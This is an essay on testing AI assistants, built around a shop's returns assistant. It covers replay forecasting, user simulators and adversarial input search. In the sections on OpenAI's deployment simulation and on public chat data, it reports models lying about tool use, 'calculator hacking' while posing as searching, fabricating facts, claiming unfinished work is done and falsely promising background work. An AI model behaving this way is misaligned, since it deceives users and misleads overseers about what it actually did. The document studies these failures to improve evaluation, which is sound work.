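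A study of medical advice shows that honest people can get poor results from a capable model. A later revision of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises the study, in which Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios. Some participants used one of three language models to decide what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, and a control group did so without them. The models performed strongly when tested alone, but the people who used them were no better than the control group at choosing the right kind of care and worse at identifying relevant conditions.

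Bean and colleagues found that the gap arose because people and models exchanged incomplete information and because people had trouble using the models' suggestions. A test that gives the model a complete scenario misses both problems. Testers of the returns assistant should therefore judge a session by whether the right parcel ended up in the post, since the customer can misread a correct answer.

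Experts don't necessarily do better. The same summary describes a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which access to a language model did not significantly improve 50 physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well alone. Neither result shows that the systems gave wrong answers to clearly worded questions. The members of the public were also making simulated decisions, and people with real symptoms might have given more detail, or panicked and given less.

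### Clumsy inputs

The shop will get more realistic mistakes by recreating the conditions that cause them than by asking testers to put some in. Testers who are asked for mistakes will usually write a complete, well-ordered request and misspell a few words. The shop can instead have them write on a phone while standing up, describe an order from memory, or use the assistant in their second language. One of them might send, "hola las botas too small, no have number, maybe is in email of my husband." The message mixes two languages, lacks an order number and may refer to somebody else's account. The assistant should ask for something that identifies the order, and it should not open the husband's order history based on a guess.

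*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) measured how the way a patient's message is written affects the medical advice that models give. The researchers started with 61 summaries of cancer patients, each with a patient's question, and 147 health questions from the discussion site Reddit. They made nine changes that were meant to preserve the medical content, including typing errors, extra spaces, capital letters, exclamation marks, uncertain language and more dramatic language. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered each version three times. The researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to get further resources such as tests.

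The researchers compared the effect of each change with the variation they got by asking the original question again. The table gives the increases, in percentage points, for the advice about managing at home. The last column counts cases in which the changed message led a model to recommend home care although clinicians had recommended more care.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly reduced care |
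|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Typing errors had a real effect, but it was among the smaller ones in the last column, and they did not significantly increase the overall rate at which models reduced care. Dramatic language did the most harm, but that result needs some caution because a small language model, Llama-3-8B, rewrote the messages to make them colourful. The researchers checked the changes by hand, but the rewritten messages were 10% to 15% longer than the originals, so the rewriting may have altered more than the tone. The results for spaces and lower case are easier to interpret because a simple program made those changes and couldn't have altered what the patient said.

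Gourabathina and colleagues also tested models on 1,333 exam-style and dermatology cases. Diagnostic accuracy fell by 7.5% on average when the models read the altered case as a text, and by 7.6% when they had to gather the facts over several turns. They conclude that conversation makes the problem worse, but the two figures are nearly the same.

The models are old, and newer ones may do better. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) notes that language models handle slang and typing errors better than earlier systems did, though unusual slang, rare dialect phrases and irrelevant details can still mislead them. A change in advice isn't always an error, since a doctor might also respond differently to a frightened patient. For this reason, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) collects answers from both clinicians and models on vignettes altered in gender, style and format.

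It matters more to the shop that no patient made any of these errors. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to include natural human variation. Their altered messages still contain every fact in the originals, while people who write clumsily often leave facts out. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku became less accurate when patient details were missing. Some loss of accuracy is inevitable, since nobody can diagnose from facts they don't have. For an assistant that can ask questions, the useful test is whether it asks for the missing details.

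### Inventive inputs

The returns assistant can look up orders, so a customer whose flat has flooded might ask it for a list of everything she has bought in the past two years, with prices, to send to her insurer. Her request is reasonable, and a helpful shop worker would print the list. But the designers built the assistant for returns, and it might misread her message as a request to return all the clothes she bought in that time.

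To elicit such requests, testers have to let people decide what to use the system for. A charter that describes a return doesn't allow that. NIST did this by starting with a "Free Play" session, in which field testers used the application to learn about any topic they liked. The shop could let people keep the assistant for a week and then ask what else they had tried to use it for. It should also keep bringing in new people. *Exploratory Testing* (2017) reports focus groups with practitioners, one of whom said that the team found new defects every time new people joined.

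After launch, the public is the richest source of inventive inputs, but failures are hard to find among millions of conversations when nobody knows what they look like. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method used at OpenAI that doesn't require anyone to specify the failure in advance. Language models read past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, and look for ones in which the user's mood got worse. They then work out whether ChatGPT did something that might have caused the change, and group similar problems together.

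Some of the failures came from users who expected something ChatGPT could not do. One user waited several hours for work that ChatGPT had promised to do in the background, although it had no way of doing so. Returns customers could easily make a similar assumption and tell the assistant to message them when the refund arrives. Another user gave an ambiguous description of an Excel macro, and ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant before supplying code that deleted whole rows without making a backup. The mistake was discovered only when the user ran the code and complained. A returns assistant that misread an ambiguous request and refunded the wrong item would be making a very similar mistake.

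Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave. Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates, which could still be low. If 2% of other conversations contained a violation, about 4% of these would. A worsening mood can therefore help reviewers choose which conversations to read, but it doesn't prove that the model failed. OpenAI ran the analysis on its own product, and outsiders can't easily check it.

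The method also depends on somebody being unhappy, because the search starts from conversations that went badly. Sheahan reports that the models did find some problems that users seemed not to have noticed. The customer who wanted to return her coat will complain if the shop refunds her boots instead, but a customer who gets both refunds by mistake may well thank the shop, and the search could miss that error.

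### Limits of human sessions

Sessions use a lot of staff time. Jonathan Bach expected three sessions per tester on a typical day, but over two months his team averaged about two, and testers spent only about a third of their time testing. The reviews were also a lot of work for the test manager, but when the team tried dropping them, the session sheets got worse. At two sessions a day each, ten testers could complete 100 sessions in a working week. If each session included six conversations with the returns assistant, the shop would have 600 conversations.

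That is enough to find fairly common problems. If testers wrote as customers do and one conversation in 200 involved a change of mind, the shop would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one such conversation in the week. For something that happens once in 100,000 conversations, the chance would be about 0.6%. Language models that play users can produce many more conversations for the same money. But human testers can choose their inputs deliberately instead of at random. Once a tester suspects that the assistant acts too soon, she can spend the rest of the session on changes of mind, however rare they are. She may show that a failure exists, but she can't tell from a few sessions how often it will occur.

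Testers also differ from customers. NIST describes its field testing as taking place in "pseudo-real world conditions," and someone planning an imaginary trip faces no consequences if the plan is wrong. Recruiting real customers and giving them a real item to return reduces the problem. But testers become less like ordinary customers with practice, so each person's first session may be the most realistic. After three days, for example, a tester has learned that the assistant works better when it gets the order number first, and starts to supply it.

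This conflicts with another finding from the focus groups in *Exploratory Testing*, that results depend heavily on the tester's skill. A newcomer writes natural messages but may miss a subtle error or not know how to pursue it. The shop can get around this by pairing the newcomer with an experienced tester. James Bach describes sessions in which one person works at the keyboard while others watch, and a watcher breaks away to investigate anything odd. A customer could type while an experienced tester watches in silence. Afterwards, the tester could reproduce any failure on another machine.

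Reproducing a session may be hard. Itkonen and Mäntylä found that exploratory testers had trouble recording what they had done and what had happened. With a chat assistant, the software can largely solve this problem by saving every message, lookup and refund. But the session is still hard to rerun, because the customer's later messages depend on the assistant's replies. The shop can resend her first message to a new version of the assistant. But her second message was "the brown ones," in answer to a question about which boots she meant, and if the new version asks for her postcode instead, the recorded reply makes no sense.

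## Replaying and simulating users

The shop has two ways to avoid using recorded answers that no longer fit the conversation. In the first, called replay, it keeps a real conversation up to one of the customer's messages and has the new version of the assistant write only the next reply, without using the customer's later messages. In the second, it uses a user simulator, a language model that plays the customer and answers whatever the assistant asks. Either method can produce many thousands of conversations.

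### Forecasting from old conversations

OpenAI uses replay to forecast how a new model will behave after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarises the method, which the company calls Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the details in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. There are five steps:

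1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Write fixed grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and have another language model count the replies that show it. The share it finds is the forecast.
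5. After release, apply the same grading to the new model's real replies and compare the results with the forecast.

The tester can keep many turns of the original conversation, including the old model's replies. If a customer wrote "the brown ones" in answer to the old returns assistant's question, the new version reads both messages and writes the next reply. The tester doesn't have to guess what the customer would have said afterwards, but the test ends with that reply, and an assistant that answers well here could still refund the wrong order two turns later. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. However, they graded only the last reply in each conversation, and some of a returns assistant's mistakes would take longer to appear.

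The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file. Their main test was a forecast for GPT-5.4 in 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned unsafe or disallowed content, such as harassment. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. The researchers also worked out what they would have forecast for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 using replay.

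Replay was good at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. The researchers compared it with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The comparison covered nine content categories over three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Over all 27 cases the results were closer, with replay right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

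Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. The models all scored zero on those prompts, so the prompts predicted no direction of change, and the researchers counted ties as wrong. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7, which is too few cases to say how much better replay is. But the ties are a weakness of Challenging Prompts, because extremist replies became more than five times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and the prompts showed no change.

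### How accurate the rates were

OpenAI reports that the forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or about 7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
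| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. Replay predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. A forecast of no change from GPT-5.2 would have been too low by a factor of about 3.

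The assumption of no change was hard to beat in general. Replay came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was slightly worse on average on the score the researchers had chosen in advance, which measures how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were right. Three categories largely determined that average. Replay gained a lot on lying about tools, but lost more on fabricated facts and calculator hacking combined.

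Replay had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. This favours replay, since developers most need warning of large changes. But they don't know before release which categories will change a lot, so they can't tell which forecasts to trust.

The researchers registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026. After the model came out, they improved their method and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so both sets were blind. The first set didn't beat the assumption of no change either.

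Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replay can reveal a new kind of failure. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that auditing replayed conversations would have caught it before that model's release. The model behaved in a new way in response to old, ordinary user messages. However, this is a single case, and the researchers already knew about the failure when they looked for it.

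The model also has trouble telling replayed conversations from real ones. The researchers had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were tests, and it labeled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of the conversations in each of six groups of conventional tests. It flagged audits in which a language model invents the whole scenario far more often than it flagged replayed conversations.

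### Separating the causes of error

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the live product, or because people's conversations have changed since the recordings. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by making one more measurement after release, in which GPT-5.4 replayed conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4 itself. Call the forecast rate *F*, the rate in this extra replay *S*, and the real rate *R*. Then:

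*F* / *R* = (*F* / *S*) × (*S* / *R*)

*F* and *S* come from the same model and test environment, so the difference between them is due to the old conversations. *S* and *R* come from the same model and period of use, so the difference between them is due to the environment. Suppose the forecast (*F*) is 10 in 100,000, the extra replay (*S*) gives 20 and the real rate (*R*) is 40. The old conversations and the environment have then each halved the forecast, leaving it at a quarter of the real rate. If one had halved it and the other had doubled it, the two errors would have cancelled out and the forecast would have been right by luck.

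The largest errors came mainly from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies through different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its test environment but can't control what users ask. A developer can also check for such faults before release by having the current model replay its own conversations and comparing the resulting rates with the real ones.

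Tools make the environment harder to reproduce. If the shop replays last month's conversations, a coat that a customer wanted to return may already be back in the warehouse, in which case the order lookup will give a different result. If the assistant issues a refund on the live system during the replay, the shop will pay her twice. Williams and colleagues dealt with this by having a second language model make up the tools' responses. They tried it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent.

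They then measured how often a judge model mistook a replayed continuation for the real one. It did so 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no extra help. The rate rose to 49.5%, about the level of guessing, when the simulator had the results from the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, while also strengthening the judge, so a different judge might be better at telling the two apart. The shop could give its own tool simulator a dated copy of the order database.

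### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, could take their place. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024. They then graded the replies in 19 categories and compared the rates with those in ChatGPT.

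Williams and colleagues report that the forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were wrong by an average factor of 2.44 for WildChat and 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Individual forecasts could be much worse, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. But calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1's replies about as often as it had in ChatGPT, even though the conversations dated from well before that model existed.

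Forecasts from WildChat were far worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, including lying about tools, promising to work in the background and claiming that unfinished work is done. The errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. A few very bad forecasts may dominate that figure, because the average error over all eight misalignment categories, including these six, was only a factor of 3.6. The forecasts for the six were also significantly worse on a separate statistical measure.

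One reason may be that the conversations are short. About two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. ChatGPT conversations also involve much less agent work than those with a dedicated coding agent, so WildChat might do even worse at forecasting a true agent's behaviour. The returns assistant is an agent, so the shop shouldn't expect much from public chat data.

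### Uses that no log contains

Replay can find messages that customers have sent but testers have overlooked. In the earlier notation, these messages are in *P* \ *T* until the shop replays them. But like a held-out test set, replay can't supply messages missing from the records.

Larger logs help when the missing messages are merely rare. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, so estimating such rates takes more than counting the failures in a sample.

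Even a large log from the old system can't show how people will use a feature that system lacked. Suppose the shop's assistant learns to arrange exchanges. The old log may contain a few customers who asked for an exchange and were refused, and after that most customers probably stopped asking. It won't contain anyone choosing between the three sizes that the new assistant offers, or trying to exchange one pair of boots for two pairs of sandals. Williams and colleagues warn that their results come from successive versions of GPT-5 and don't show that replay works when a model's abilities change suddenly.

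Smaller changes in how people use a model also matter, such as those that come with the seasons, the news and new tools. The researchers first sampled conversations from long periods, but a later analysis suggested that the most recent ones would give better forecasts. The results also depend on the grader. To detect some kinds of dishonesty, the grader has to read the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative in future models.

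### A language model as the customer

A user simulator doesn't need a log, so the shop can use one to test exchanges before any customer has asked for one. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a widely used test of this kind, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The shop tasks include returns. A test runs as follows:

1. An author writes a private instruction for the customer. In one example she is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money. She is in debt, sad and "very brief."
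2. A language model receives the instruction and writes the customer's first message. The agent can't see the instruction.
3. The agent looks up orders, follows the shop's policy and replies. The simulator sees the reply but not the lookups.
4. The two continue until the simulator writes a stop signal.
5. A program checks whether the order database has ended up in the one correct state and whether the agent told the customer any figures she needed.

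Since the simulator words its messages differently each time, testers can run one instruction many times to see whether the agent is consistent. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^*k*, the chance that the agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials has a success rate of 75%, but its pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%.

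The scoring works only if each task has one correct outcome. If an instruction didn't say how the customer wanted her refund, for example, the simulator might choose a gift card in one run and PayPal in the next. The authors therefore tested and rewrote each instruction until they were confident it was unambiguous. This makes the scores reliable but excludes customers who haven't decided what they want.

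The boots-and-coat customer could appear in such a test, because she ends up wanting to return only the coat. But an author would first have to think of her change of mind and write it into the instruction, since the simulator varies only the wording. *T1-Bench* (2026), a newer test of agents in several kinds of service, also prompts a language model to play a customer with a predefined goal.

### Comparing simulators with people

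Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, and ran the same tasks with 31 user simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Most of the general-purpose simulators produced higher success rates, up to 77.8%. A company that relied on the simulator with the highest rate would expect the agent to fail 22% of the time, but it failed 36% of the time with people.

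The researchers also combined six scores into an index of how closely a simulator resembles people, with a maximum of 100. Four scores compare conversational habits, one compares how often the agent succeeds, and one compares the ratings users give the agent afterwards. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

For each habit, the score is 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*), where *M* is the simulator's rate and *H* is the human rate. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns and GPT-4o in 1.0%, which gives a score of about 7. People used polite words in 15.3% of their turns and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives a score of about 48. Because the formula compares averages, a simulator could score well even if none of its conversations seemed human.

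People gave less information at a time than the simulators did. In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The human customer replied with only the name and postcode, and later said he wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same details in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns instead of eight.

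People also reacted differently from simulators when something went wrong. When the agent had the wrong airline reservation, one person just repeated that it was the wrong one. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right one and told the agent to go ahead with another change in the meantime. Across all tasks, simulators made fewer accusations than people. GPT-4o also suggested a different approach in 19.1% of its turns, compared with 8.4% for people, which made the agent's job easier.

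*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in a study of 146 people planning trips, meals, gifts and courses of study. People more often worked step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts.

The agent's lower success rate with people than with simulators may partly reflect how closely each followed the script. τ-bench counts a conversation as a failure if the customer departs from the instruction, even if the agent does everything she asks. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures.

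The human conversations may also be tidier than real ones. A language model checked how well each participant had played the part, and the researchers kept only the conversations that passed. In a trial on 51 conversations, the model rejected 6 of the 40 that a person considered acceptable. If the model tended to reject the more confused or careless participants, the gap between simulators and customers is larger than the study found.

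### Differences between speakers

Changing the model that simulates the user can change an agent's score even when the agent stays the same. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 shop tasks, with four models as the customer. GPT-4o succeeded in 67.0% of the tasks when Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could easily mistake that difference of about 9 percentage points for an improvement in the agent.

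The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of the tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They had set the levels by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. For each group of people, they measured the gap at each level between the agent's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people. The calibration error is a weighted average of these gaps, and the table gives it in percentage points for participants aged 18 to 34. A lower figure means that the simulator better predicted how the agent did with that group.

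| Participants | Agent's success with them | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

Among these young participants, the simulator was least accurate for Indian participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among US participants of all ages, its error was 20.3 points for speakers of that dialect and 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). This difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. The differences in success between countries were not significant.

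Part of each calibration error is probably due to chance. An agent whose true success rate on a task is one in five has about a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. That would put the task at the hardest level, with an apparent success rate of zero, and people would then seem to do surprisingly well on it. This effect can't easily explain the difference between dialects, because the researchers used the same simulator results for every group.

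The simulated customers used polite words in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions roughly twice as often. Telling the simulator to be less polite made it a better guide for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but a worse one for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians. Giving the simulator a name and a city from a particular country reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 for Kenya. The shop therefore can't assume that a simulated customer called Ramesh from Mumbai will write like its Indian customers.

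Simulators can also mislead developers about what to fix. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulators and 45 with people, and judged the agent to be at fault in 48.9% of those with simulators but only 24.5% of those with people. With people, the customer usually caused the failure, through a misunderstanding or by leaving something out. A team that saw only the simulated failures might work on the agent's order lookups, when teaching the agent to check what the customer means would help more.

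### Training simulators on real users

Language models are trained to be clear and helpful, so they are poor at simulating people who are neither. One remedy is to train a model on users' messages instead of assistants' replies. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) did this with WildChat, pairing each conversation with a generated summary of what the user wanted. The resulting simulators include UserLM-8B.

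Zhou and colleagues' comparison included UserLM-8B and three other models trained to imitate people or users. All four scored lower on the index than the best prompted model, which scored 76.0. The best of the four scored 67.2, and UserLM-8B scored 62.0. UserLM-8B put nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details into each message as people did, and it sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. The agent succeeded less often with these four simulators than with people, but the researchers attributed this to the simulators' trouble following instructions.

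The comparison is somewhat unfair to training, because these models are small and WildChat users were talking to a general chatbot, not returning a product. Zhou and colleagues suggest training on a separate set of human conversations. Prompting didn't solve the problem either. When they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, its politeness moved closer to the human level, but it expressed too much uncertainty and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

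*Controllable User Simulation* (2026) compares simulators with WildChat users in a different way, by the length of their conversations and messages.

| Source of the user's messages | Turns | Words in the longest message |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 4.3 | 252 |
| Model trained on user messages, no further guidance | 3.6 | 137 |
| Prompted with a persona and goal | 7.9 | 150 |
| Prompted with a scenario | 8.6 | 146 |
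| Prompted with a scenario and a length limit | 4.5 | 160 |

The trained model ends conversations too soon, and the prompted ones mostly go on too long. Limiting the length nearly corrects the number of turns, but it hardly helps with the longest messages. People probably reach 252 words by pasting things in, as the customer did with her two confirmation emails. A simulator that rarely writes long messages is therefore unlikely to send one like hers.

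Like replay, a trained simulator relies on past conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) addresses this by training a second simulator on later conversations with different assistants, then checking whether assistants trained with the first simulator also do well with the second. This is a sensible test of whether a result carries over to newer users.

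### Simulating difficult customers

Another approach is to add the missing behaviour deliberately. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, start with a cooperative simulator like the one in τ-bench and add one of four behaviours:

- **Unavailable services.** The customer also asks for things the agent has no tool for, such as a window seat when the booking system can't reserve one.
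- **Tangents.** The customer chats about unrelated interests and complains if the agent ignores them.
- **Impatience.** The customer may become angry when the agent fails or takes too long. The chance of anger rises each time, and once angry, the customer stays cynical.
- **Incomplete messages.** The customer writes very brief messages, modelled on real ones, or sends a message that breaks off partway through.

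A separate module tracks which facts the customer has given. If a message breaks off before the order number, the module marks the number as unsent, and the simulator supplies it later. The researchers also rerun any conversation in which the customer fails to communicate everything the task requires, so when the agent fails, it can't be for lack of information.

Shim and colleagues tested five models as agents, including GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, and found that uncooperative customers significantly reduced their success. Incomplete messages and requests for unavailable services led the agents to use their tools badly, while tangents and impatience disrupted how they handled the conversation. When the researchers trained small models only with cooperative customers, the models improved much less at serving uncooperative ones.

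These simulators behave more like real users only in the ways their designers chose, and even then only partly. Every simulated customer eventually supplies all the facts, but some real customers never find the order number, or give the wrong one and insist on it. The frequency of each behaviour is also artificial. If the assistant fails with 30% of impatient simulated customers, the shop has found a weakness, but it needs its own logs to learn how many real customers are impatient.

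### Combining the methods

Replay uses real people's wording and can forecast rates, within the limits of the log. Simulators can hold a whole conversation and test new features, but they are poor at predicting how often an agent will fail with real customers. Before the shop adds exchanges, it could replay recent returns conversations to check that the new version still handles returns as well as the old one, and use several simulators to test exchanges. Some of the private instructions should describe customers who change their minds, since the simulators are unlikely to do so unprompted.

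Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. People would be especially useful for testing the exchange feature, because the shop can't learn from the log how customers will use it. If a tester asks to exchange her boots for her sister's coat, the shop can write that request into the simulator's instructions and run it a thousand times.

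## Why unconstrained search finds failures that do not matter

Repeating one exchange request a thousand times shows how often the assistant gets that request wrong. To find failures on requests that nobody has written, the shop could have a program change the message between runs and keep the versions that the assistant handles worst. A simple search of this kind has four steps:

1. Start from a message that the assistant handles correctly, such as the kettle request.
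2. Change the message slightly, for example by swapping a word or adding a few characters.
3. Send the new message to a test copy of the assistant and score the response, with more points the further the refund is from what the customer was owed.
4. Keep the change if the score went up, and go back to step 2.

These steps don't reward the search for staying inside *P*, the set of messages that could arise in use. The assistant is likely to fail more often on strange messages, because the engineers have already fixed the failures they noticed on ordinary requests and the assistant's language model learned mostly from text that people wrote. Changes that make the message stranger will therefore tend to raise the score. After a few hundred rounds, the kettle request might become "kettle kettle REFUND 00000 $$$ kettle", which no customer will ever send, and the assistant might respond by refunding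 somebody's boots.

A search that picks messages at random has the same problem, because so few messages are plausible. Suppose one in a million of the messages a generator produces is plausible, and the assistant fails on 2% of the plausible ones and 90% of the others. For every plausible failure, the search returns about 45 million implausible ones. If the engineers then halve the failure rate on plausible messages, the figure rises to 90 million, so the search becomes less useful as the assistant improves. Riccio and Tonella report a similar pattern from one of their earlier experiments, in which failure-causing images were more likely to be invalid when the image classifier was good than when it was poor.

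### Three kinds of empty result

A reported failure can be empty, in the sense that it gives the engineers nothing to fix in the assistant, for three reasons.

The search may find a failure on an input that cannot occur. If a generator writes records straight into the assistant's order lookup, it may invent an order that arrived before it was placed, which the shop's real database would reject. A message of random symbols is nearly as useless for testing ordinary use.

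The search may find an input that is possible but leaves the system no way to succeed. For example, a customer with three recent orders writes "refund it please" and closes the window, so the system can't ask which order they mean, but the test counts anything except a refund for the right order as a failure.

Finally, the input may be fine but the expected answer may be wrong. Suppose a generator changes the delivery date in the kettle request from last week to last year. The expected answer is still a refund, but the returns period has ended, so the assistant is right to refuse.

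These three cases need different repairs. The shop can deal with the impossible order by changing the generator, and with the expired kettle by changing the test oracle. For the customer who closed the window, it has to work out what the best possible assistant could have done.

### A collision that no controller could prevent

In driving, simple arithmetic can sometimes show that a test was impossible to pass. A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 10 m/s (36 km/h) needs 100/14, or about 7.1 m.

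Now suppose a simulated pedestrian appears 2 m in front of the car. Even if the controller brakes fully and instantly, the car will still be moving at √(100 − 2 × 7 × 2) ≈ 8.5 m/s when it reaches her. Swerving won't help either, because the car covers 2 m in 0.2 seconds, and in that time an equally hard swerve would move it only about 14 cm sideways. A perfect controller and one that ignores pedestrians would both hit her, so the collision doesn't help a tester tell them apart.

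A search that is rewarded for collisions will put pedestrians 2 m from the car's bumper, because that always causes a collision. Such unavoidable collisions were a problem for adaptive stress testing, a method of searching driving simulators for failures.

The tester can learn about the controller from the same scene by changing what the test measures or when it starts. Impact speed depends on the controller, since a car that never brakes hits the pedestrian at 10 m/s instead of 8.5 m/s. If she appears 10 m away, the car can stop in time if it starts braking within about 0.29 seconds, so a collision would be evidence of a slow response. If she stepped out from behind a parked van, the tester could start the simulation when the van comes into view. A car that had slowed to 5.3 m/s as it approached the van could stop within 2 m. The collision may therefore result from the controller's failure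 to slow down earlier, but a test that begins with the pedestrian already in the road can't show this.

Most tasks have no such formula, so testers ask instead whether a person could do them. In a 2023 ACM Queue article, Deokuliar and three colleagues altered pictures of handwritten digits, then removed by hand the ones they couldn't identify. They reasoned that if people can't identify an image, an AI system can't either. This rule is reasonable but not strictly true, because a picture that looks completely black to a person may still contain slight differences in brightness that a program could amplify to recover the digit.

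### Image generators that changed the answer

Riccio and Tonella's 2022 study, which showed that learned filters can reject valid images, mainly compared five generators on three tasks (handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday photographs). Each generator had to produce images of a 5 or a pizza that the classifier would label as something else. The two learned filters accepted 84% of the images on average, and 220 people recruited online also judged the images, two per image.

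In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of images that people considered valid. The second is the percentage of those valid images that still showed a 5 or a pizza. Both leave out images on which the two assessors disagreed.

| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
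| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
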